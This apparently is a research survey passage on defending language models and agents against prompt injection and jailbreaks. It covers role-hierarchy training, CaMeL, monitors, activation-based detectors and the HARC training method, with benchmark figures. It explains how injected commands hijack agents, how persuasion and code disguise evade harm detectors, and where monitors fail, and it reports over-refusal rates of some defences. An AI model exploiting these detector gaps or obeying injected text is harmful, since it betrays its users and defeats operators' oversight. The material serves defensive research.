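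The researchers fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on data built with a method similar to Wallace and colleagues'. In the test, a system message told a chatbot to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and the user made one. Either the user's message or the system message also included a sentence telling the model to disregard its restrictions. A model that respects roles should be more likely to comply when that sentence is in the system message than when it is in the user's message.

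Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time when the sentence lifting the restriction came from the user and 74% when it came from the system. After fine-tuning, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. The training had made the model less sensitive to who was speaking. However, a system message that both imposes and lifts a restriction contradicts itself, so refusing may be a sensible response. The test also had only 50 cases, and the training data was a reconstruction of OpenAI's.

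In its main experiments, the team trained Llama-3-8B only on harmless examples, so the model could not memorise attacks. In each of the roughly 2,300 examples, the system message set a task, and the user's text could be read either as material for that task or as a request. The correct behaviour was always to treat the text as material.

When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the answers stayed largely the same, so the model was using the type of task as a shortcut for deciding which text to follow. They added swapped examples to the training data, and resistance to attempts to extract a secret from the system message rose from 33% to 96%. But the new model relied on position, apparently giving special authority to whatever came first. In one test, accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% when a few general sentences, such as a statement that the model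 is an AI assistant, came before the main instruction. Inserting empty tokens, or changing only the tokens' position numbers, had a similar effect.

Wang and colleagues' remedy uses those position numbers. If the last system token has position 8, the first user token would normally have position 9. They add a gap of 256 or 512 between the two and fine-tune the model with the gap in place. Token order within each message doesn't change.

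With the original training data, the gap raised Llama's resistance to extraction from 33% to 62%, and Gemma's from 70% to 92%. The gains against task hijacking were smaller, and on one of the four tests Llama fell from 90% to 85%. Swapped examples had a larger effect on Llama than the gap did. But developers can add such examples only after they discover the shortcut, and Wang and colleagues argue that there will always be more shortcuts to find. When they added the gap to training that already included swapped examples, it also did better than varying the system prompts. They tested only two roles in a fixed order, so it is unclear how well large gaps would work in an agent's history, where user messages and tool results alternate many times.

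The empty answers in *Meta-SecAlign* came from the same kind of problem. The model had learned to identify an injection by its position, and varying the position removed that shortcut. Guo and colleagues mix many kinds of task so that no simple rule earns a high reward. Both measures make known shortcuts ineffective, but high scores on the resulting tests can't prove that the model uses the role. To show that, researchers would have to repeat Wang and colleagues' comparison with a clearer system message and check that the model obeys a sentence from the system that it ignores from the user.

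Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Enemy*, train models to look for conflicts instead of relying on the boundary between roles. Before answering, the model lists every instruction in its input, states whether each one violates the system prompt, and decides which to follow. Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the method resisted 92.5% of attempts to change the model's behaviour, 98.0% of attempts to obtain private information and 90.9% of attempts to elicit harmful output. It suits attacks that blend into the surrounding text, but is less suited to an instruction that breaks no rule in the system prompt and is wrong only because the user didn't give it.

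Results for commercial models depend heavily on the test. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro by placing injections in a tool's output.

| Test | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Meta-SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (agent tasks) | 0.2% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent (agent tasks) | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| SEP (extra instruction in text to be processed) | 52.6% | 74.6% | 4.0% |

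The figures are attack success rates. Commercial systems may include other safeguards, so the comparison with an open model is not exact. Still, judging by the first two columns, these models probably do not simply ignore instructions in tool output. They resisted attempts to misuse an agent's tools but often carried out an extra request in a text, possibly because developers train hardest on attacks with serious consequences. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model, like existing defences, remains vulnerable to strong attacks that adapt to it.

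### The cost to instructions that belong in the data

Ordinary documents often contain instructions, such as a step in a manual to press a button or a request in an email for a reply by Friday. A translation that leaves out these sentences is wrong, but a test that checks only whether the model obeyed them would count the translation as a success.

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a model obeys an inserted instruction, processes it as data or ignores it. In one task, the model must list all the universities named in a text, which includes an inserted question about which state another university is in. If the model obeys, it names the state. If it processes the question as data, it adds that university to the list, and if it ignores the question, it leaves that university out. Other tasks involve counting, translation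 and editing.

None of the 48 combinations of models, defences and reasoning settings, tested across 1,168 examples, scored high on both security and fidelity. Security is the share of cases in which the model did not obey the inserted text, and fidelity is the share in which it did not omit that text. Llama 3.3 70B without a defence had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but its security was 47.8%. Meta-SecAlign training raised its security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% for security and 67.7% for fidelity. More reasoning before the answer reduced obedience, by an average of 12.6 percentage points at the highest common setting, and left fidelity almost unchanged.

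The table compares defences on Llama 3.1 8B. Obeying is scored separately because a model can both answer a question and translate it, so the rows need not add up to 100%. DefensiveTokens adds a few special tokens to the input.

| Defence | Obeyed | Left out | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| Segment embeddings | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
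| Meta-SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

Meta-SecAlign and DefensiveTokens are almost equally secure, but Meta-SecAlign led to correct processing more often. It did so in 54.0% of the cases where the undefended model had obeyed the attack, compared with 26.8% for DefensiveTokens.

The last column is a better guide to usefulness than the fidelity score, which isn't lowered by garbled outputs, off-topic outputs or refusals because they count as neither processed nor left out. These made up about 36% of ASIDE's outputs. ASIDE therefore has a slightly higher fidelity score than Meta-SecAlign, at about 75%, although it processed far fewer texts correctly.

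Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues tested the same concern by asking models to rewrite imperative sentences without carrying them out. Their 70-billion-parameter model did this correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended version. This improvement is compatible with Hermon and colleagues' finding. The training stops the model from obeying many sentences it should process, so it handles more of them correctly, but it also makes the model drop some sentences it used to keep.

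Part of this loss is avoidable. Hermon and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model further preference training that ranked processing the inserted text above leaving it out, and leaving it out above obeying it. On editing tasks, which the new training did not include, correct processing rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, and the model still obeyed the inserted text less than 1% of the time. The inserted texts were fixed in advance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the retrained model would hold up as well against an attacker who adapts.

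Some cases will remain uncertain, and the best response to them depends on what a mistake would cost. If α is the probability that a passage is an attack, Hermon and colleagues show that a system should drop the passage when:

*α > cost of dropping legitimate text / (cost of dropping legitimate text + cost of a hijack)*

In a translation service, losing a sentence might be nine times as bad as a hijack. The threshold is then 0.9, and the service should keep nearly everything. For an agent that makes payments, a hijack might be 99 times as bad as losing a sentence, so the threshold is 0.01. A model trained to apply one threshold cannot suit both applications.

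### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues wrote in the September 2026 revision of *Meta-SecAlign* that prompt injection is not solved, and they expect developers to combine trained models with controls in the surrounding system. These controls aim to limit the damage when the model obeys the wrong text.

A simple control is a monitor, a second model that reads the conversation and blocks answers that violate the hierarchy. When Guo and colleagues added one to their trained model, the paid attackers' success rate fell from 11.7% to 7.1% of tasks. The monitor also slowed an attacking model that was being trained with reinforcement learning. But on fixed sets of attacks, the monitor and similar additions, such as repeating the system's instruction after the user's message, reduced the trained model's capability by more than their benefit justified. A monitor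 is also a language model that reads untrusted text, so an attacker may be able to mislead it too.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that uses ordinary software to check an agent's tool calls instead of relying on a model to recognise an attack. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the latest meeting notes to the address a colleague gave in an email. One model reads only the user's request, never the email, and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address, finds the notes and sends them. A second model reads the email and returns the address, but it cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

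If the email contains a hidden command to forward the whole inbox, nothing will be forwarded even if the second model treats the command as a legitimate instruction, because the program has no forwarding step and the second model cannot add one. The way the software passes information around guarantees that role confusion in that model does not determine which actions the agent takes.

The email can still influence the data. It might cause the second model to return the attacker's address instead of the colleague's, and the program would then send the notes to the attacker. Only the rules can stop this, for instance by requiring the user's approval before internal notes go to an address that came from an email. Someone has to write those rules for every tool. Data escapes if they are too loose, but overly strict rules produce so many approval requests that users stop reading them.

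CaMeL also can't ensure that text is true. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, an instruction hidden in the page can distort the summary without triggering any forbidden action. Some legitimate tasks also can't be planned in advance, such as when a user asks an agent to follow the steps on a company wiki. The software then has to let the untrusted page influence the plan, at least within limits, which weakens the protection.

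The separation also depends on correct labels. If the software passes a web page to the planning model as part of the user's request, an attacker's text in that page can shape the program. He and colleagues found that coding agents can make this error with tool output. A malicious user can shape the program without any such error, because the design treats the user's request as trusted. The design can restrict which tools the user's program calls, but it cannot detect whether the text a model writes for that user is harmful.

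## Defences that read or reshape internal signals

Software restrictions can't detect a harmful request, but the model's activations may contain a signal of the harm even when its answer doesn't reflect it. Developers can read this signal while the model runs and block or check anything suspicious, or they can train the model so that the signal influences its behaviour more.

### A detector built from the harm score

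Zhao and colleagues turned their harm score into a detector called Latent Guard. They calculate the harmful and harmless centres from 100 examples of each kind, then score every new prompt and flag it if the score is positive. They take the score at the end of the instruction, before the refusal signal forms, so Latent Guard can in principle catch harmful requests that the model would accept and clear harmless ones that it would refuse.

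The researchers compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of prompts each detector classified correctly. It covers only prompts that the protected model had handled wrongly, by refusing a harmless request or accepting a harmful one.

| Protected model | Harmless but refused: Llama Guard 3 | Harmless but refused: Latent Guard | Harmful but accepted: Llama Guard 3 | Harmful but accepted: Latent Guard |
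|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 84.4% | 100% | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0% | 78.5% | 37.3% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 50.0% | 91.6% | 59.4% | 54.6% |

The harmless requests come from a collection meant to provoke unnecessary refusals, so the false-alarm rates on them (up to 21.5% for Latent Guard and 50% for Llama Guard 3) are weak evidence of how often either detector would flag an everyday question. Rates that high in ordinary traffic would be far too high.

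The full comparison also includes three kinds of successful jailbreak, for a total of 15 results. Latent Guard did better in 11, tied in one and did worse in three. Its biggest advantage was on persuasion prompts, of which Llama Guard 3 recognised between 0% and 17.8%. Latent Guard still missed at least a quarter of them on every model.

Latent Guard also adds little computation, because it uses activations that the model computes anyway. Its result is ready before the model writes its first word. Llama Guard 3 is about as large as the models it protected here, and it has to be run separately on every prompt.

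Zhao and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning that removes a model's safety behaviour also changes the harm score. They trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests they had not seen in training, but the harm scores of those requests hardly changed. The researchers conclude that Latent Guard would still flag such requests.

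The training in this test adjusted the models only to produce compliant answers, so it did not directly target the activations that Latent Guard reads. Fine-tuning a model specifically to lower its harm score might give a different result. A working detector must also keep giving harmless requests low scores, and stable scores on harmful requests do not establish that it will.

### Detecting a change of task

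A harm score is the wrong tool for detecting an injected request that looks innocuous, such as one to forward meeting notes. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, instead look for "task drift", any departure from the user's instructions that outside data causes. They compare the problem to one in operating systems, some of which require that a region of memory hold data or executable code, but not both. The equivalent rule for language models is that outside text is only data, so an instruction in a web page breaks it even if following the instruction would do no harm.

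Their detector, TaskTracker, reads the model's activations twice, once when the model has only the user's task and again when it has also processed the outside data:

*activation delta = activation after task and data − activation after task alone*

In an invented example, an activation has two numbers and is (2, 1) after the model reads only the user's task. Reading a clean page changes it to (2.2, 1.1), a delta of (0.2, 0.1), while reading a page with an injected command changes it to (2.3, 4), a delta of (0.3, 3). A linear probe can learn that a large second number in the delta indicates a new task. Subtracting the first activation removes much of what is specific to the user's request, so the same probe can work for many requests.

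For both readings, the researchers wrapped the input in a prompt asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, and recorded the activation at the last token before the model's answer. This focuses the activation on the model's current tasks. They later found that the wrapper may not be necessary.

The probes were trained on paragraphs containing harmless extra tasks, such as trivia questions, and tested on malicious instructions, jailbreaks and programming tasks. The best probe for each of six open models, which had 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, had an AUROC of at least 0.99. Since the training data contained no malicious instructions, the probes could not have learned to detect harm.

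The probes might still have learned to detect a sudden change of subject, or just the presence of a question. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested both possibilities on the smallest model. When the injected question was about the same paragraph as the user's, AUROC was at least 0.98 at every layer they tested. They then compared these injections with clean text in which the same questions occurred naturally. AUROC fell to about 0.6 in the first layers but was still at least 0.989 in the later ones. This suggests that the later layers distinguish a question addressed to the model from one that is only part of the text.

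TaskTracker detects whether the model has encountered an instruction, not whether it will obey it. A second version measures the distance between learned summaries of the two readings, and these distances were similar whether or not the model carried out the injected task. An operator may want to know about every hostile page, including those the model would have ignored, but some of these alarms will interrupt work that the attack would not have affected.

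The method also can't distinguish an attack from an instruction the user wanted the agent to follow, such as steps on a company wiki, unless the software records that the user delegated authority to that page.

TaskTracker's AUROC fell to 0.934 on a harder private collection of about 13,000 examples, which included long documents, code, several languages and subtle injections. A commercial classifier trained on similar examples scored 0.959, and Prompt Guard, an open classifier from Meta, scored 0.728. Retraining TaskTracker on data like the test set raised its score to 0.989. This increase suggests how much an operator could gain by training on examples from the actual application.

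### Detecting a shift of attention

A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it updates the activation at a later one. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head distributes a total weight of 1 across the tokens available to it. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that in some heads, much of the weight from the last prompt token goes to the user's or developer's instruction when the data is clean, but shifts to the injected command during an attack. The original instruction received less attention under more successful types of attack.

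The detector measures this shift with a focus score. In the public version of the code, the score for one head is:

*focus = attention to the instruction / (attention to the instruction + attention to the data)*

If a head puts a weight of 0.30 on the instruction and 0.20 on the data, its focus is 0.60. If an injection changes the weights to 0.10 and 0.40, focus falls to 0.20. The detector averages the scores of a few selected heads and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold.

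Hung and colleagues selected the heads using 30 random sentences, with and without a very simple injected command. They kept a head only if its average focus on clean sentences, minus four standard deviations, was higher than its average focus on attacked sentences, plus four standard deviations. Only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B passed. On one dataset, these heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads.

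Like TaskTracker, this detector can detect injected requests that look harmless. Its AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 on two public datasets, across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. However, both datasets consisted of short, single exchanges, whereas agents read long tool results full of structured data.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the detector on agents in work sponsored by the security company HiddenLayer. When they selected heads using the same kind of simple sentences as the original work, the average AUROC was 0.97 on one of the same public datasets but only 0.57, close to chance, on tasks from AgentDojo. On those tasks, the focus scores of clean and attacked inputs largely overlapped. Hung and colleagues had found that longer data lowered the score only slightly, but they had not tested inputs of this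 kind.

Kawasaki and Lee's own detector, AttnDA, uses all the heads and learns a weight for each:

*weight = (mean focus under attack − mean focus on clean data) / (variance under attack + variance on clean data)*

This is the covariance-based formula from the experiments on steering towards the system message, but without the correlations between heads. That formula worked poorly for steering, but a detector only has to separate two groups.

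The new weights can also use heads that pay more attention to the user's instruction during an attack. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all such heads, which made up about 42% of the heads in Qwen2-1.5B on AgentDojo.

The table shows the average AUROC on AgentDojo for detectors trained on different data. The last column shows results for an ordinary linear probe on the final layer's activation at the last token.

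| Training data | Attention Tracker | AttnDA | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| InjecAgent | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| deepset (single exchanges) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

AttnDA and the linear probe both worked well on AgentDojo when their training examples came from AgentDojo itself, but no detector did much better than guessing there when the examples came from anywhere else, including another agent benchmark. Across all pairs of different datasets, AttnDA averaged 0.79, Attention Tracker 0.75 and the linear probe 0.58.

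These figures are very uncertain because GPU memory limited Kawasaki and Lee to 51 AgentDojo samples, split between training and testing. The linear probe was also simple. Abdelnabi and colleagues' probes, which subtract the first reading and use earlier layers, generalised much better to unfamiliar attacks, although they were tested mostly on short documents.

Reading attention adds only a few milliseconds, but standard software for recording it stores the attention between every pair of tokens. For an input of 2,048 tokens, this raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, compared with 2.2 gigabytes for the linear probe. Kawasaki and Lee point out that both attention detectors need only the last token's attention, so better software could avoid most of the extra memory use.

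### False alarms in deployed systems

AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. Because attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate at that threshold largely determines whether the detector is usable.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes deployed defences against injection as working in layers. A fast filter examines everything, then a language model checks whatever the filter flags, taking about a second per item. A probe suits the first layer because it reuses the agent's own activations. The probe doesn't block anything itself, so a false alarm leads to one extra check.

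Suppose an agent reads 100,000 tool results, of which 100 contain an injection. A probe that detects 95% of the injections and falsely flags 1% of the clean results will flag 95 injections and 999 clean results. About 91% of its alarms are false, but running the second check only on flagged results takes about 18 minutes of computing time, instead of 28 hours for all 100,000. If the probe flags 20% of the clean results, the second check takes more than five and a half hours. In both cases, the five injections that the probe misses don't reach the second check.

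A detector's false-alarm rate can rise sharply when it is moved to agents. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports rates from 0% to over 90% for a range of injection detectors on harmless tool results. ProtectAI v2, a text classifier, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of tool results in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench, both agent benchmarks. Because an agent reads several results per task, these false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of AgentDojo's tasks. Another detector, Wolf Defender, flagged 0.9% of AgentDojo's results and would have stopped 3.1% of its tasks.

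Probes on activations can raise false alarms too. To train probes for agents, researchers usually label a moment positive if the agent has just read a tool result with an injection, and negative otherwise. The two groups also differ in position, length and formatting, and *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* warns that probes can rely on these differences. That paper cites probes for multi-turn agents with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on held-out data, but a high score doesn't rule out this problem if the held-out data has the same differences. Comparing two copies of the same conversation, one with the injection and one without, would be a better test.

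Developers can also detect jailbreaks with linear probes, which take little compute. Kawasaki and Lee describe work by Cunningham and colleagues, who trained such probes on the intermediate activations of an unmodified model. These probes detect dangerous content, so they complement injection detectors but can't replace them.

### Training harm and refusal to rise together

Detectors leave the model unchanged, but HARC, a training method that Chua and colleagues developed from their analysis of jailbreaks, changes how strongly the model's harm and refusal signals respond to harmful content. It is meant to ensure that the model refuses when it registers harm, whereas hierarchy training teaches a model whose instructions to follow.

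The training uses two measurements on each prompt. The first, *h*, is the cosine similarity between the harm direction and the activation at the end of the instruction. The second, *r*, is the similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the end of the template. The loss, which training tries to reduce, depends on whether the prompt is harmful:

*loss on a harmful prompt = max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − r)*

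*loss on a harmless prompt = max(0, h) + max(0, r)*

This is a hinge loss, so each part becomes zero once the measurement passes a set point. Suppose a harmful prompt has *h* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1. The harm signal is already above 0.5 and adds nothing, so the whole loss of 0.4 comes from the refusal signal. Training then pushes *r* upwards until it reaches 0.5. For a harmless prompt with *h* = 0.05 and *r* = −0.2, the loss is 0.05, and training pushes only the harm signal down.

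Chua and colleagues apply the same loss to the answer, using the two response-side directions. This second part is for attacks that disguise the harm in the prompt but not in the answer.

Two further terms complete the training objective:

*total loss = prompt loss + response loss + refusal-text loss + 10 × change from the original model*

The refusal-text loss trains the model to explicitly refuse harmful requests. The last term protects the model's abilities by penalising changes to its next-token probabilities in harmless conversations, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is zero when the trained model gives the same probabilities and about 0.19 when it gives each token 0.5. Because the term has a weight of 10, a divergence of 0.19 adds 1.9 to the total loss. The researchers gave this term the most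 weight because they consider ability the easiest property to damage.

The method also limits how much of the model changes. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, with about 1% as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B. The hinge losses apply to at most four layers, chosen because harm and refusal are well separated there and each concept has similar directions in prompts and answers. These directions change during training, so the method recalculates them every 200 steps.

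The hinge loss raises both the harm and refusal signals on harmful training prompts and lowers both on harmless ones. Chua and colleagues call this "coupling", but no term in the loss makes one signal depend on the other, so a link between them can only develop indirectly. After training, the harm and refusal directions in the selected layers were more similar than before, and persona and rewriting attacks produced activations like those of plain harmful prompts. These changes are consistent with a stronger link. A direct test would be to steer the model along the harm direction before and after training and compare how often it refuses.

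### What the training achieved

Chua and colleagues tested HARC against rewriting, persuasion, code disguise and a nested fictional scenario, using 100 prompts for each attack. The average attack success score fell by a factor of about 4.7 on both models, from 0.430 to 0.092 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 on Qwen-2.5-7B.

According to the paper's appendix, these scores are average grades, not shares of successful attempts. A language model graded each answer from 1 (declines) to 5 (complies fully), and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers complied fully and the rest refused, or that every answer gave only general information with a warning. The success rates cited in the discussion of harm signals above, 47% for rewriting and 35% for code disguise on the original Llama model, are also rescaled average grades.

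The table compares HARC with other defences. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests in XSTest, a public test set, that the model refused.

| Method | Llama: attack score | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen: attack score | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.324 | 16.5% |
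| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 100% |
| CAST | 0.355 | 28.3% | 0.589 | 12.6% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |

Circuit Breakers and RepBend train a model to change its activations on harmful inputs, and CAST adds a refusal direction while the model runs. RepBend had the lowest attack score on Qwen because the model refused everything. HARC had the lowest over-refusal on both Llama and Qwen. Its average on five ability tests was almost the same as the original model's (0.670 against 0.668 on Llama, 0.717 against 0.714 on Qwen). On CoCoNot, a second over-refusal test, refusals rose slightly on Llama, from 7.4% to 8.1%, and fell on Qwen, from 9.4% to 4.2%.

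Much of the improvement comes from terms other than the hinge losses. The researchers trained versions with some terms removed and tested them on three of the four attacks. On Llama, the refusal-text loss and the term that protects ability alone lowered the average attack score from 0.492 to 0.233. Adding the prompt loss lowered it further to 0.120, adding the response loss instead lowered it to 0.113, and adding both lowered it to 0.120. On Qwen, the prompt loss alone gave a lower attack score than both together (0.147 against 0.173).

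Chua and colleagues argue that both hinge losses are needed for the best balance between robustness and over-refusal. The full method had the lowest over-refusal rate of the versions compared, but on Llama the rate was 3.5%, compared with 3.9% for the prompt loss alone, a difference of about one request in a test of 250.

HARC also reduced attack scores on larger models, from 0.618 to 0.064 on Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 on Qwen-2.5-72B. But over-refusal on CoCoNot rose from 2.0% to 7.4% on the Llama model and from 2.7% to 14.8% on the Qwen model, so the low over-refusal of the smaller models did not fully carry over.

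### Attacks that leave little signal

Latent Guard and HARC both depend on harm showing up somewhere in the model's activations. Code disguise, which makes a harmful prompt look harmless along both directions, was the hardest attack for HARC to defend against. HARC training lowered the attack's score only from 0.350 to 0.290 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.417 to 0.340 on Qwen-2.5-7B, and the disguised prompts still produced activations like those of harmless ones.

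Chua and colleagues suggest that the training has little effect on activations nearly perpendicular to both directions because it can only amplify an existing signal. The formula doesn't support this explanation. For an activation of a given length, a small push along a direction changes its cosine similarity with that direction most when the two are perpendicular, so the hinge loss should act strongly on such prompts if they appear in training. More likely, the harmful training data did not include these attacks, and what the model learned from other requests did not transfer to them. Their proposed remedy, including disguised prompts when calculating the directions, seems worth testing under either explanation, and the second explanation suggests adding them to the training data as well.

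Persuasion causes a similar problem for Latent Guard, whose harm score is often negative for reworded requests. A detector that read the response-side harm signal might catch some of these attacks, since that signal was strong for reworded requests even when the prompt-side signal was not. But the model would have to begin its answer before the detector could act, so the software would need to hold back the first part of the answer.

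Injection detectors may most easily detect the attacks that would have failed anyway, as Gupta and Tembey's probe did on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A detector's average score over a collection of attacks can hide this, so an operator should also measure how many of the successful attacks it catches.

Attackers who can observe a detector's decisions, or who have a copy of the model, can also search for inputs that it misses.

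### Who can use these defences

A business that uses a closed model through an interface cannot run these detectors or train the model with HARC. Hung and colleagues suggest that a provider could release summary figures such as the focus score. Customers would then be able to set their own thresholds without access to the model.

An attacker who can fine-tune a model can undo HARC quickly. Training on about 160 harmful examples returned the protected Llama-3.1-8B to its original behaviour, while Circuit Breakers still gave partial protection until about 400. Chua and colleagues attribute HARC's weakness to the fact that it changes only a small part of the activation space, which they say is also why it does so little damage to the model's abilities.

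Latent Guard's harm score survived a similar amount of fine-tuning, though on different models. This could help a provider that lets customers fine-tune a model but runs it on its own computers. Even if a customer's training removed the model's refusals, the provider could still read the harm score and block the request. The score offers no protection against someone who has downloaded the model's weights, because they can run the model without the detector.
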